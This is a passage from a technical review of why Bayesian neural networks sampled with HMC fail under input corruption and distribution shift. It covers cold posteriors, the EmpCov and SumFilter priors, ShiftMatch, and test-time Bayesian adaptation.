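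If this calculation is right, SGLD's undetermined first-layer weights were about as random as HMC's, yet SGLD was still the most robust method in the table. Random weights on constant directions may therefore explain only part of HMC's poor robustness on the 20-layer network. The follow-up explains why ensembles, SWAG, dropout and mean-field inference do well but doesn't discuss SGLD, and the direct evidence for the mechanism comes only from small networks. Comparing the first-layer weights of the SGLD and HMC samples would show whether they have the same spread.

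One known bias of SGLD comes from batch noise, which acts only on weights that affect the training predictions. This noise could move the sampler towards different solutions for those weights without affecting the undetermined ones.

### Does being further from the posterior make a method more robust?

After seeing these results, Izmailov and colleagues suggested that the gains of Bayesian methods on corrupted data "may be a sign of *poor* posterior approximation". They pointed out that the two cyclical samplers matched HMC more closely than plain SGLD did but were less accurate on corrupted data.

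Any method that clearly beats HMC in accuracy has to make different predictions. HMC labels 70.9% of the images correctly and SGLD 78.8%, so they must choose different labels on at least 7.9% of the images. But differing from HMC doesn't by itself improve accuracy. The single network's predictions differ the most from HMC's in the table, and its accuracy is practically the same as HMC's.

The other six approximations show no clear relation between distance from HMC and accuracy. The correlation is about −0.1, but it would be clearly positive if the suggestion were right. Among the four samplers, the less accurate ones tend to be closer to HMC, but four related methods aren't enough to establish a rule. Even the closest sampler, cyclical SGLD, beats HMC's accuracy by more than five points.

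Seligmann and colleagues provide a larger comparison. They trained 15 methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of 20-layer network and measured their distance from the released HMC predictions. These are some of the results at the lowest corruption level:

| Method | Accuracy | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Several mean-field fits, a newer optimiser | 84.5% | 0.145 |
| MultiSWAG | 90.0% | 0.147 |
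| Several dropout networks | 89.0% | 0.158 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 0.196 |
| Mean-field | 83.9% | 0.222 |
| Single network | 87.2% | 0.238 |

Across all 15 methods, distance from HMC and accuracy are almost uncorrelated (about −0.05). The two methods closest to HMC differ by more than five points in accuracy. At the middle corruption level, MultiSWAG was closer to HMC than a deep ensemble and slightly more accurate, with 83.9% against 83.8%.

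In this comparison, the single network reached 92.5% on clean images, nine percentage points more than the one in the 2021 runs, so the two teams must have trained under different conditions. Part of the gap with HMC therefore reflects those conditions rather than the quality of the approximation. Still, the data give little support to the idea that poor approximation makes a method robust. It matters more which parts of the posterior a method gets wrong. Mean-field inference and deep ensembles both avoid random weights along input directions that are constant in the training data, but an ensemble also covers several different solutions, and the two methods' accuracies differ considerably.

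In the same measurements, HMC was too cautious under mild corruption. At the lowest corruption level, its confidence was 6 points below its accuracy, while the single network's confidence was 8 points above its accuracy.

### Cooling the posterior

Researchers can also make HMC itself behave more like ordinary training. A cold posterior raises the usual one to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

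At $T = 1$ the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP solution. For an undetermined weight, raising a Gaussian with variance $\alpha^2$ to the power $1/T$ changes the variance to $T\alpha^2$. At $T = 0.001$, a standard deviation of 0.1 falls to about 0.003, which makes the random signals about 30 times smaller.

Izmailov and colleagues first repeated their test on noisy MNIST digits at $T = 0.001$, and HMC now did about as well as the ordinary network. They expected lower temperatures to help a great deal on the full set of CIFAR-10 corruptions too.

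In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues found that this was mostly not the case. They tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on MNIST, each with two prior variances. The two lowest temperatures clearly helped with Gaussian noise but made no significant difference under most other corruptions. In the main MNIST comparison, at $T = 0.01$, cooling helped with some kinds of noise, hurt under brightness changes and stripes, and did not significantly change the average. On CIFAR-10, cooling helped with noise, but the overall gain was marginal and accuracy on clean images fell significantly.

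At $T = 0.001$ the random weights on the border pixels are nearly zero, but HMC still did not recover on brightened digits, so these weights can't be the main reason the fully connected network fails on them. MAP did much better on brightened digits, so cooling must eventually help if the chain reaches the MAP solution. The chain may not have reached it at these temperatures. Low temperatures also make sampling harder, and in the 2021 experiments on film reviews the team had to use more precise arithmetic and smaller steps.

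Even cooling's success with noisy inputs has two possible explanations. Cooling shrinks weights that the training data don't determine, but it also favours settings that fit those data better. Izmailov and colleagues first explained their result by the difference in fit. A typical HMC sample fits the training data less well than an ordinary network does, and they suggested that averaging samples no longer makes up for this when the inputs are noisy. Changing the temperature affects both the size of the undetermined weights and the fit, so these experiments can't show which one explains the improvement.

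Izmailov and colleagues later looked for signs that solutions that fit less well are more fragile. They took a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted its loss across a random plane through its weights, on increasingly noisy images. The loss rose less at the trained solution than at random points nearby. This agrees with the explanation, but random points in a plane are not posterior samples, so the result may be weak evidence of how those samples behave.

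### The separate argument about clean images

Cold posteriors were already controversial for a different reason. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks need them even on familiar data and that the ordinary posterior predicts worse than a single trained network. Izmailov and colleagues disagreed and blamed data augmentation for most of the effect. They ran the 2020 team's own sampler on CIFAR-10 with and without randomly altered copies of the images, and with two kinds of normalization:

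| Training | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalization, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalization, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped by about four points with augmentation and hurt by two to three points without it, regardless of the normalization used. A plausible reason is that altered copies give the network additional information about each image, while the likelihood still counts each image once. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ counts each image $1/T$ times, or ten times at $T = 0.1$. Cooling may therefore correct for a likelihood that understates the amount of data.

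Results on the film reviews were similar, without any augmentation. HMC had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$, out of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the 2020 code on the reviews with its default settings at $T = 1$, they got 85.5% accuracy, whereas the 2020 paper reported about 81%.

This is good evidence that augmentation causes the effect on CIFAR-10. Cold posteriors can still be useful, because most people who train image classifiers use augmentation and there is no agreed likelihood for it. The evidence doesn't apply directly to corrupted images. None of the networks in the HMC experiments used augmentation, so augmentation can't explain why cooling helped with noisy digits.

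### Larger networks that start from pretrained weights

Most networks in current use are far too large for HMC, and many start from weights that someone else has already trained on a broader dataset. Seligmann and colleagues compared approximate Bayesian methods under these conditions. They used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift arises naturally:

- identifying 182 animal species in photographs from new camera locations
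- assigning satellite images from other years to 62 kinds of building and land use
- recognising 1,139 genetic treatments in images of cells from new experimental batches
- estimating wealth from satellite images of Africa
- detecting toxic comments that mention particular demographic groups
- predicting star ratings from the reviews of new customers

All the networks except the one for wealth started from pretrained weights. For these, the team applied most variational methods only to the last layer. With mean-field inference, this made training take two to four times as much compute. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute as one network.

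On the three image classification tasks, combining several networks was always more accurate under shift than using one, even though all the networks started from the same pretrained weights and at first differed only in their last layers. Replacing each network with a SWAG or dropout version improved accuracy only a little more. Mean-field inference was about as accurate as ordinary training on the animal and satellite images, but significantly less accurate on the cell images. On the wealth task, all the methods were about equally accurate, and the deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with the true values.

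The two text tasks reversed this ranking. Mean-field inference was among the most accurate methods under shift, and ensembles were no better than their individual members. The team suspected that ensemble members which start from the same pretrained weights reach nearly the same solution. That can't be the whole explanation, since the image networks also shared a starting point and did benefit from ensembling. Short training is also unlikely to be the cause, because the team updated the toxic-comment network 84,000 times, compared with 97,000 for the animal network. They also checked whether mean-field inference did well only because it wasn't applied to the earlier layers, but versions of dropout and SWAG restricted to the last layer were still less accurate on the customer reviews.

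Higher accuracy didn't bring better calibration. In toxic comment detection, the ordinary network's confidence was 32 percentage points above its accuracy on the demographic group where it was least accurate, and mean-field inference was no better calibrated on that group. On customer reviews, mean-field inference was significantly more overconfident than ordinary training. Both text tasks used the same small language model, DistilBERT, so these results may not hold for other models.

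In a seventh dataset, most of the accuracy lost under shift came from batch normalization, not inference. The network normalized the shifted images using averages from the training images, which no longer suited them. Computing the averages from each test batch instead eliminated the gap between familiar and shifted images.

These experiments compare approximations only with each other, so they can't show whether the true posterior would do worse than any of them. No approximation was reliably the most robust. The experiments also fix the early layers, which removes the random first-layer weights that caused trouble in the small networks. But whichever part of the network is treated as random can still contain weights that the data don't determine. The Laplace approximation, for example, centers a Gaussian on the trained weights, with a precision equal to the prior's precision plus the curvature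 of the training loss. Where the data don't determine a weight, the curvature is zero and the prior's spread remains. Applied to the last layer, this method was well calibrated on the animal photographs but significantly less accurate than the others on the satellite and cell images. Drawing more samples hardly helped. The team saw this as a fundamental failure of the approximation but did not trace it to undetermined weights.

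The same reasoning applies to large language models that people adapt with low-rank adapters. An adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, so that a layer computes

$$W_0 x + BAx$$

Suppose we treat $A$ and $B$ as random, and the layer's inputs $x$ never vary along some direction in the fine-tuning text. The data then can't determine how $A$ responds to that direction. A Laplace approximation or an unrestricted Gaussian would leave that response with its prior spread, while a mean-field approximation would usually make it much narrower. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't automatically safe either, because it usually starts $B$ at zero and $A$ at small random values, and without weight decay the undetermined part of $A$ keeps its random starting value while $B$ grows. A small fine-tuning dataset leaves more such directions, much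 as 50 training digits did on MNIST. The loss of accuracy depends on how far new text moves the layer's inputs along these directions and on how large the adapter's contribution is compared with that of $W_0$.

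## Can a better prior repair the failure?

A prior that is narrow only for the weights the training data don't determine should make the Bayesian model average more robust, with inference as exact as before. But it is hard to find one that doesn't also constrain the weights the network needs.

### Changing the scale or the shape

Izmailov and colleagues tested four standard families of priors on MNIST, each at several settings: Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t, and one they call exp-norm. The Student-t, like the Laplace, has heavy tails. Exp-norm has density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert w\rVert^p/2\alpha^2)$, which is Gaussian at $p = 2$ and has heavier tails when $p$ is smaller. They tested the Student-t and exp-norm priors only on the fully connected network.

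| Prior | BMA compared with MAP on corrupted digits |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Worse on practically every corruption, at every scale |
| Laplace | Better on stripes, about as poor as the Gaussian under Gaussian noise |
| Student-t | As good or better under shearing, scaling, rotation and shifting, much worse under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog |
| Exp-norm | As good under shot noise, better on stripes, worse elsewhere |

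No prior matched MAP across all the corruptions, and exp-norm also lowered accuracy on clean digits.

A narrower Gaussian prior shrinks the undetermined weights, but it shrinks all the others too. In the linear model from before, with 60,000 examples and noise variance 1, cutting the prior variance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the standard deviation of the weights along constant directions from 0.1 to 0.01. But along a direction with input variance 0.01, it also reduces the learned weight from 86% to 6% of the value that would fit the data best.

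Changing the shape helps even less. Suppose that noise puts the values $c_1, \dots, c_k$ on $k$ pixels that were black throughout training. A first-layer unit's input then changes by $\sum_i c_i w_i$. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, this change has variance

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i c_i^2$$

which depends on the prior's variance but not on its shape. A Laplace prior with the same variance as a Gaussian produces more weights near zero and a few larger ones, and over many pixels the total disturbance is about the same. The exp-norm weights aren't independent unless $p = 2$, but their density depends only on the length of the weight vector, so this prior treats every direction alike. None of the four families distinguishes a border pixel from one in the middle of the digit.

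### A prior built from the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed a prior that makes this distinction, which they call EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". They first subtract the mean from the training inputs and compute the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

The weights leading into each first-layer unit then get the prior

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

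Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and multiplies a variance, so it isn't squared as in the earlier formulas. The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the variance above zero in every direction. All later layers keep the usual Gaussian prior.

Suppose that the combination $x^\top p$ has the same value $c$ on every training example, where $p$ is a vector of length one. Then

$$\Sigma p = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top p) = \frac{c}{n-1}\sum_i x_i = 0$$

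because the centred inputs sum to zero. The prior variance of the weights along $p$ is therefore only $\epsilon$. Along a principal component with variance $s$, it is $\alpha s + \epsilon$.

Take two neighbouring pixels that always have equal values in training, with variance 1. Every entry of $\Sigma$ is then 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.000001$, the two weights have almost the same variance as under the usual Gaussian prior, but they are now almost perfectly correlated:

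| Prior | Standard deviation of $w_1 + w_2$ | Standard deviation of $w_1 - w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Gaussian, variance 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| EmpCov | 0.200 | 0.0014 |

The training data still contain no information about $w_1 - w_2$, so its posterior is the same as its prior, which is now 100 times narrower. If a corrupted image has the values 1 and −1 at these pixels, the random signal is therefore 100 times smaller. The sum of the weights, which the network needs, can still vary freely.

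EmpCov also helps with directions that are nearly constant. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the posterior variance in the linear model becomes

$$\frac{1}{1/(\alpha s) + ns/v}$$

where $v$ is the noise variance. When $s$ is small the prior keeps this low, and when $s$ is large the data do. With 60,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $v = 1$, the posterior standard deviation peaks at 0.014, for $s$ of about 0.04. Under the usual prior it approaches 0.1 as $s$ goes to zero.

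For a convolutional network, the team computes $\Sigma$ from the image patches that the first-layer filters see.

It may seem like cheating to build a prior from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues consider EmpCov valid because it uses the training inputs $X$ but not the labels $y$. A classifier models only the labels given the inputs, so Bayes' rule allows a prior that also depends on the inputs:

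$$p(w \mid X, y) \propto p(y \mid X, w)\; p(w \mid X)$$

The labels enter once, through the likelihood. If they also shaped the prior, the posterior would count the same evidence twice.

This rule still permits priors that would make the failure worse. Wang and Aitchison point out that Arnold Zellner's 1986 prior uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, so weights are largest where the inputs vary least. They suspect that Zellner's prior suits data whose informative inputs have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative. EmpCov therefore depends on an assumption about which inputs matter. In the linear model with $\alpha = 0.01$, EmpCov learns only 6% of a useful weight along a direction with input variance 0.01, just as the shrunken Gaussian did.

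### What EmpCov fixed

With EmpCov, the BMA performed better on most corruptions for both the fully connected network on MNIST and the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It became competitive with deep ensembles, particularly on noisy images and on images from other sources. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant whose log-likelihood and calibration error consistently matched the ensemble's. EmpCov changes only the first-layer prior, so these results are good evidence that first-layer weights caused much of the failure in these small networks.

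One exception on CIFAR-10 was reduced contrast, where the BMA still did worse than MAP. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average colour. This shrinks the differences between pixels instead of creating new ones, so it probably activates few of the weights that EmpCov makes small.

The convolutional network on MNIST improved less. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.73% to 96.5%. Accuracy under brightness and fog corruptions hardly improved, and accuracy on digits with a stripe fell slightly.

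Izmailov and colleagues designed a separate prior, SumFilter, for brightness and fog. When a corruption adds the same amount to every pixel, a filter's output changes in proportion to the sum of its weights. SumFilter multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace density on that sum:

$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I)\times \text{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}\ \Big|\ 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

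A filter whose weights sum to zero doesn't respond to a uniform change in brightness. With the SumFilter prior, which favors such filters, the convolutional network matched or beat MAP on all the MNIST-C corruptions except edges and impulse noise. It did not improve under the added Gaussian noise, where EmpCov had helped. On the fully connected network, SumFilter helped only with brightness and fog.

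These results confirm the team's diagnosis of the brightness problem, but they are weaker evidence of general robustness. The team designed SumFilter after seeing which corruptions caused trouble and then tested it on the same ones. SumFilter also assumes that overall brightness doesn't matter for the label, which is true for classifying digits but not, for example, for telling day from night.

EmpCov is one of a family of priors that differ in the variance they assign to each principal component of the training inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tried variances proportional to $\lambda^i$ for the $i$-th component, with several values of $\lambda$ below one. Faster decay helped on MNIST under Gaussian noise and with zigzag lines, while slower decay was better under translation and fog. The best rate therefore depends on the corruption, which is usually not known in advance.

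They give an example in which following the input variance would be a mistake. Suppose someone writes digits on many different wallpapers. The wallpaper pattern may vary much more than the digit, so EmpCov would leave the network free to use the wallpaper and restrict its use of the digit.

### Ten misleading pixels

Shift-MNIST is a real dataset with a similar problem. Its training images contain ten altered pixels that perfectly reveal the label, but its test images don't have this clue. A network that learns to rely on those pixels does badly on the test images.

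| Method | Accuracy, fully connected | Accuracy, convolutional | Log-likelihood, fully connected | Log-likelihood, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.70% | 48.63% | −0.527 | −2.206 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.73% | 72.99% | −0.527 | −1.041 |
| BMA, Gaussian prior | 90.83% | 64.27% | −0.598 | −1.326 |
| BMA, EmpCov prior | 86.95% | 64.41% | −1.146 | −1.450 |

The ordinary BMA was more accurate than MAP on both networks, but much less accurate than the ensemble on the convolutional one. EmpCov barely changed accuracy on the convolutional network, and on the fully connected network it was less accurate than every other method. It also lowered the log-likelihood on both networks, with the larger drop on the fully connected one.

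Izmailov and colleagues found that the largest principal components of these training images put a lot of weight on the misleading pixels. For example, if each of the ten pixels is white for one digit and black for the rest, it is white in about a tenth of the images and has a variance of about 0.09, while an ordinary border pixel has a variance close to zero. EmpCov therefore allows large weights on the misleading pixels, and the predictions change more when the clue disappears.

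A prior computed only from the inputs can't prevent this failure. The inputs show whether a pixel varies, but only the labels could show whether that variation is relevant. Here even the labels would be misleading, because they agree perfectly with the ten pixels throughout training.

The same corruption can thus call for opposite priors, depending on what the network should learn. EmpCov protects against inputs that were constant in training but vary at test time. It doesn't protect against Shift-MNIST, where inputs that varied in training stop varying, because it is narrow only in directions where the training inputs were constant.

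### Correcting the test images

Wang and Aitchison moved the idea behind EmpCov from the prior to the likelihood. Multiplying every input by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and using an ordinary Gaussian prior gives the first layer's outputs the same distribution as EmpCov does, so one can transform the inputs instead of changing the prior.

Their own method, ShiftMatch, uses a different transformation. Let $\tilde{H}_{\text{test}}$ contain a batch of test inputs with their mean subtracted, and let $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ be the covariance matrices of the test and training inputs. ShiftMatch replaces the test inputs with

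$$\tilde{H}_{\text{test}}\;\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\;\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. The first matrix removes the correlations in the test batch, and the second puts in those of the training data. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uncorrelated, the method multiplies each one by the ratio of its standard deviation in training to that in the test batch. A pixel that never varied in training has a ratio of zero, so any noise on it disappears before it reaches the random weights. Uniform brightening also disappears, because the method replaces the test mean with the training mean.

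The method repeats this correction at every layer. It doesn't change the training data, because the two covariance matrices are the same in that case. The training likelihood and the posterior therefore stay the same, so Wang and Aitchison could reuse the released HMC samples. EmpCov, by contrast, changes the posterior and so requires a new HMC run.

They tested it on the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. For comparison, they also tried a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel, where a channel is the output of one filter across the image. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, at the highest corruption intensity:

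| Method | Matching means and variances | ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HMC | 21.9 | 24.6 |

ShiftMatch improved HMC's accuracy about twice as much as the ensemble's. HMC had been less accurate than the ensemble, and with ShiftMatch the two were about equal, though HMC used far more computation. Wang and Aitchison describe their method as perhaps the first Bayesian one to clearly outperform plain deep ensembles, but a plain ensemble doesn't use the corrected images.

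Most of HMC's gain came from matching means and variances, and correcting spatial correlations added only 2.7 points. Random first-layer weights can change a channel's mean and variance, but so can many other effects of a corruption, so the gain doesn't show how much of the original loss came from constant directions. Wang and Aitchison found that correcting only the input images worked much worse than correcting every layer, although it still beat uncorrected HMC. This suggests much of the damage in this network arises after the first layer, where EmpCov has no effect.

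ShiftMatch can also undo blur, which the theory of constant directions explains poorly. Blurring weakens the fine detail in an image by scaling each spatial frequency by a fixed factor. Matching the covariance restores each frequency to its strength in the training data. Wang and Aitchison prove that this recovers the original image exactly, given unlimited data and a blur that weakens every frequency without removing any completely. Moving a digit sideways isn't this kind of change, and ShiftMatch did poorly on translated MNIST digits.

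ShiftMatch was less successful on calibration, where the plain ensemble had the lowest error. Wang and Aitchison suggest that ShiftMatch gives up a little calibration for a large gain in accuracy, and they warn that calibration errors are hard to compare between methods whose accuracy differs this much. ShiftMatch had little effect on detecting CIFAR-100 images but raised HMC's score for detecting house numbers from 0.874 to 0.920.

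Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruptions, because one image isn't enough to estimate a covariance matrix. It still helped, but less, when half the images were clean and half were corrupted. It needs little training data. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 newly collected images worked almost as well as the original training set.

The method also treats any difference between the test batch and the training data as corruption. If a batch of undamaged digits contains only 1s, its covariance differs from the training set's because of what the images show, and correcting that difference would distort good images. The same could happen when a hospital that treats mostly severe cases uses a network trained on the general population.

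### Updating the weights from unlabelled images

ShiftMatch uses the test images to change what enters each layer but leaves the posterior over the weights alone. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, also use them to update the weights. In the standard Bayesian model, unlabelled images can't do this, because the model assumes that the distribution of images is independent of the weights that determine the labels. Zhou and Levine therefore add an assumption, that every test image has one clear label even if nobody knows what it is. For $m$ test images $\tilde{x}_j$, the log posterior becomes, up to a constant,

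$$\log p(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \frac{\tilde\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(y \mid \tilde{x}_j, w)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted labels and $\tilde\alpha$ sets the strength of the assumption. The last term favours weights that make confident predictions on the test images.

Confident predictions aren't necessarily correct, and the added term can work against EmpCov's remedy. For example, suppose a logistic model has score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_2$ was zero throughout training and is now random noise with values 3 or −3. With $w_1 = x_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, the noise has no effect, and the model gives a probability of 0.73, with an entropy of 0.58. With $w_2 = 2$, the noise alone determines the predicted class, but the entropy falls below 0.05, so the added term favors this harmful weight.

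The method Zhou and Levine actually use has some protection against this. They train ten networks and fit a narrow Gaussian around each one with a version of SWAG. At test time, they adjust each network to predict more confidently, penalize it for moving away from its Gaussian, and average the ten predictions. For undetermined weights, SWAG's Gaussians are centered near zero and have little spread, so the penalty should keep those weights small. The method doesn't use HMC samples, and a posterior with the full prior spread along constant directions would protect it much less.

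These are their results with a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption intensity:

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59.90% | −1.892 | 0.249 |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.72% | −1.535 | 0.168 |
| Ensemble, normalization from test images | 85.99% | −0.472 | 0.032 |
| Bayesian adaptation | 87.77% | −0.426 | 0.030 |

As with ShiftMatch, most of the improvement comes from recomputing the means and variances on the test images. An ensemble that adjusted only its normalization layers to increase its confidence, without the Bayesian penalty, reached 87.28%. The Bayesian part of the method therefore added about half a percentage point.

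Averaging mattered more for the quality of the probabilities. When the researchers adapted a single network without the penalty for five passes over the test images instead of one, its accuracy rose from 84.29% to 85.16%, but its log-likelihood fell from −0.786 to −0.848. Each network's predictions become more confident as it adapts, so only disagreement between networks can still show that an image is difficult.

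On ImageNet, Bayesian adaptation had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, at 63.04% averaged over all corruptions and intensities. But its accuracy was close to zero at the most severe reduction in contrast. An image with almost no contrast may not have a clear label, and forcing the network to be confident about such images can make it worse.

An earlier paper, *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), uses unlabelled images for nearly the opposite purpose. Its method adds a term to variational inference that makes predictions more uncertain on target inputs far from the labelled data and less uncertain on those nearby. This assumes that distance from the labelled data is a good guide to how uncertain the network should be. The assumption may fail for a badly pixelated photograph that people can still recognise.

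### A prior for each new input

A more recent proposal makes the prior depend on the input the network is classifying. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, motivate it with a case much like the black pixel. A logistic model has two inputs, one of which is constant in training, so the data can't separate that input's weight from the intercept. They argue that when that input takes a new value, the model should become less certain even before anyone knows the label.

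With two classes, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of the first class on training input $i$, and $p_*$ the same probability on the new input. Their prior is then

$$p(w \mid x_{1:n}, x_*) \propto p_*(1 - p_*)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1 - p_i)$$

Each factor is largest at a probability of one half, so the prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions. The training labels then pull the predictions on the training inputs towards the correct answers, but the new input has no label to do this.

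Under this prior, if $x_2$ in the two-input logistic model was zero throughout training and equals $c$ now, only the factor for the new input constrains $w_2$. Averaging over $w_2$ then gives a probability of exactly one half for any $x_1$ and any nonzero $c$, however small. This prevents a confident mistake, but when $x_2$ is only noise it also discards a correct answer that MAP would have kept, so it doesn't help if the goal is accuracy on corrupted images.

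Slavutsky and Blei's algorithm only approximates this prior, so it may behave less drastically. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a second network to produce a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights for each new input. To simulate shifts, it draws many small samples from the training set, some of which differ by chance from the whole. This adds the assumption that future shifts resemble unusual selections of the training data. A pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every sample, so the samples can't simulate a shift in which that pixel lights up.

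They tested the method on three CIFAR-10 corruptions, on photographs of faces and on small numerical datasets. In all the image tests, it was more accurate than three methods based on distance from the training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, however, 10% of the training images had the corruption, compared with 90% of the test images, so the network learned from examples of the shift. The HMC networks had seen none. They also didn't compare the method with HMC or EmpCov, so it is unclear whether the method would repair the failure found in 2021.

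Other researchers specify the prior over the network's outputs instead of its weights. As *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) explains, one chooses a set of "measurement" inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and defines a joint distribution over the function values there:

$$p\big(h(x_1), \dots, h(x_m)\big)$$

A prior on functions makes it easier to express a belief such as "a little noise shouldn't change the answer" than a prior on individual weights does. It is harder to find a network that behaves that way. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this by adjusting the network's non-linear activation functions as well. They found that even a network with one wide hidden layer could then match the desired distribution over functions.

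Whether such a prior would help with constant directions depends on the measurement inputs. If they all come from the training images, their border pixels are always black, so the weights on those pixels don't affect the function values that the prior describes. The prior can restrict these weights only if some measurement inputs have brighter borders. Such inputs are easy to add for image noise, but for a new camera or hospital, one would have to guess which relations among the inputs will break.

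## Is the fault in the inference, the prior or the measure of success?

The EmpCov prior made two small networks more robust while leaving inference as exact as before, which suggests that the fault lies in the prior rather than the sampler. A short proof supports this by showing that if an exact Bayesian model average keeps losing to MAP, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. The proof doesn't settle how to judge a network on unfamiliar inputs, which researchers still disagree about.

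### When no method can beat the average

Suppose that the true weights $w^*$ come from the prior, and that the labels come from the likelihood with those weights, both in training and at test time. After we have seen the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of $w^*$ is by definition the posterior. The probability that a new input $x$ has label $y$ is therefore

$$\overline{p}(y) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

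which is exactly the BMA. Let some other method, such as MAP or a deep ensemble, report probabilities $q(y)$ instead. Its expected log loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) is

$$-\sum_y \overline{p}(y)\log q(y) = H[\,\overline{p}\,] + \text{KL}(\overline{p}\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero when $q = \overline{p}$ and positive otherwise. So the BMA has the lowest expected log loss of any method.

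The proof holds even if $x$ is unlike the training inputs, as long as whoever chose $x$ knew no more about $w^*$ than the training data reveal. It also extends to other scores. Choosing the label with the highest $\overline{p}$ gives the best expected accuracy because that label is the most likely to be right. In regression, the posterior mean gives the lowest expected squared error.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used this fact to test their small-batch sampler. They generated artificial data from small networks with weights drawn from the prior, so the ordinary posterior had to be best. Both HMC and their sampler predicted best at temperature 1. On real data, which was not generated this way, their sampler did better at lower temperatures.

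### What one lost comparison shows

The guarantee holds on average over the weights that the prior allows, and MAP can do better for many of them. In the two-input ReLU network from earlier, $w_1 = 1$, $w_2$ is undetermined and has prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the second input, which was always 0, is now 3. MAP predicts 1 and the BMA predicts 1.76.

| True $w_2$ | Correct output | Squared error, MAP | Squared error, BMA |
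|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 3.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 7 | 36 | 27.43 |
| Average over $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ | | 4.91 | 4.33 |

MAP is closer to the truth whenever $w_2$ is below about 0.13, which happens 55% of the time under the prior. The BMA still has the lower average error because its error is smaller when $w_2$ is large. It would keep this advantage even if the prior were moderately wrong and $w_2$ really came from a narrower Gaussian, until the standard deviation fell below about 0.65.

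MAP ignores the new input by default, which happens to be correct when the true value of $w_2$ is 0. Ignoring it is nearly always correct on corrupted digits, because specks in the margin don't change which digit someone wrote.

Losing one comparison is therefore weak evidence against the prior. Even a test set of 10,000 images provides less evidence than its size suggests, because the same fixed relation between images and labels underlies all of them. The evidence is strong because so many weights are undetermined. One Gaussian weight has an 8% chance of falling within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, but the chance that 100 independent weights all do so is about $10^{-110}$. To ignore specks on 100 border pixels, a network needs weights this close to zero or later layers that happen to cancel the specks' effect. Either is practically impossible under the usual prior.

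*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020), by Andrew Gelman and Yuling Yao, recommends using the cases in which a Bayesian method fails to learn what is wrong with its prior, because Bayesian procedures are "optimal only when averaging over the prior distribution". Doubts about the sampler's convergence bear on the size of the loss but not on this argument.

### Why the training data don't reveal the mistake

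Bayesian statisticians often compare priors by the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigned to the training labels before seeing them. For an undetermined weight $w_2$ with an independent prior, it is

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})\,dw_{\text{rest}} \times \int p(w_2)\,dw_2$$

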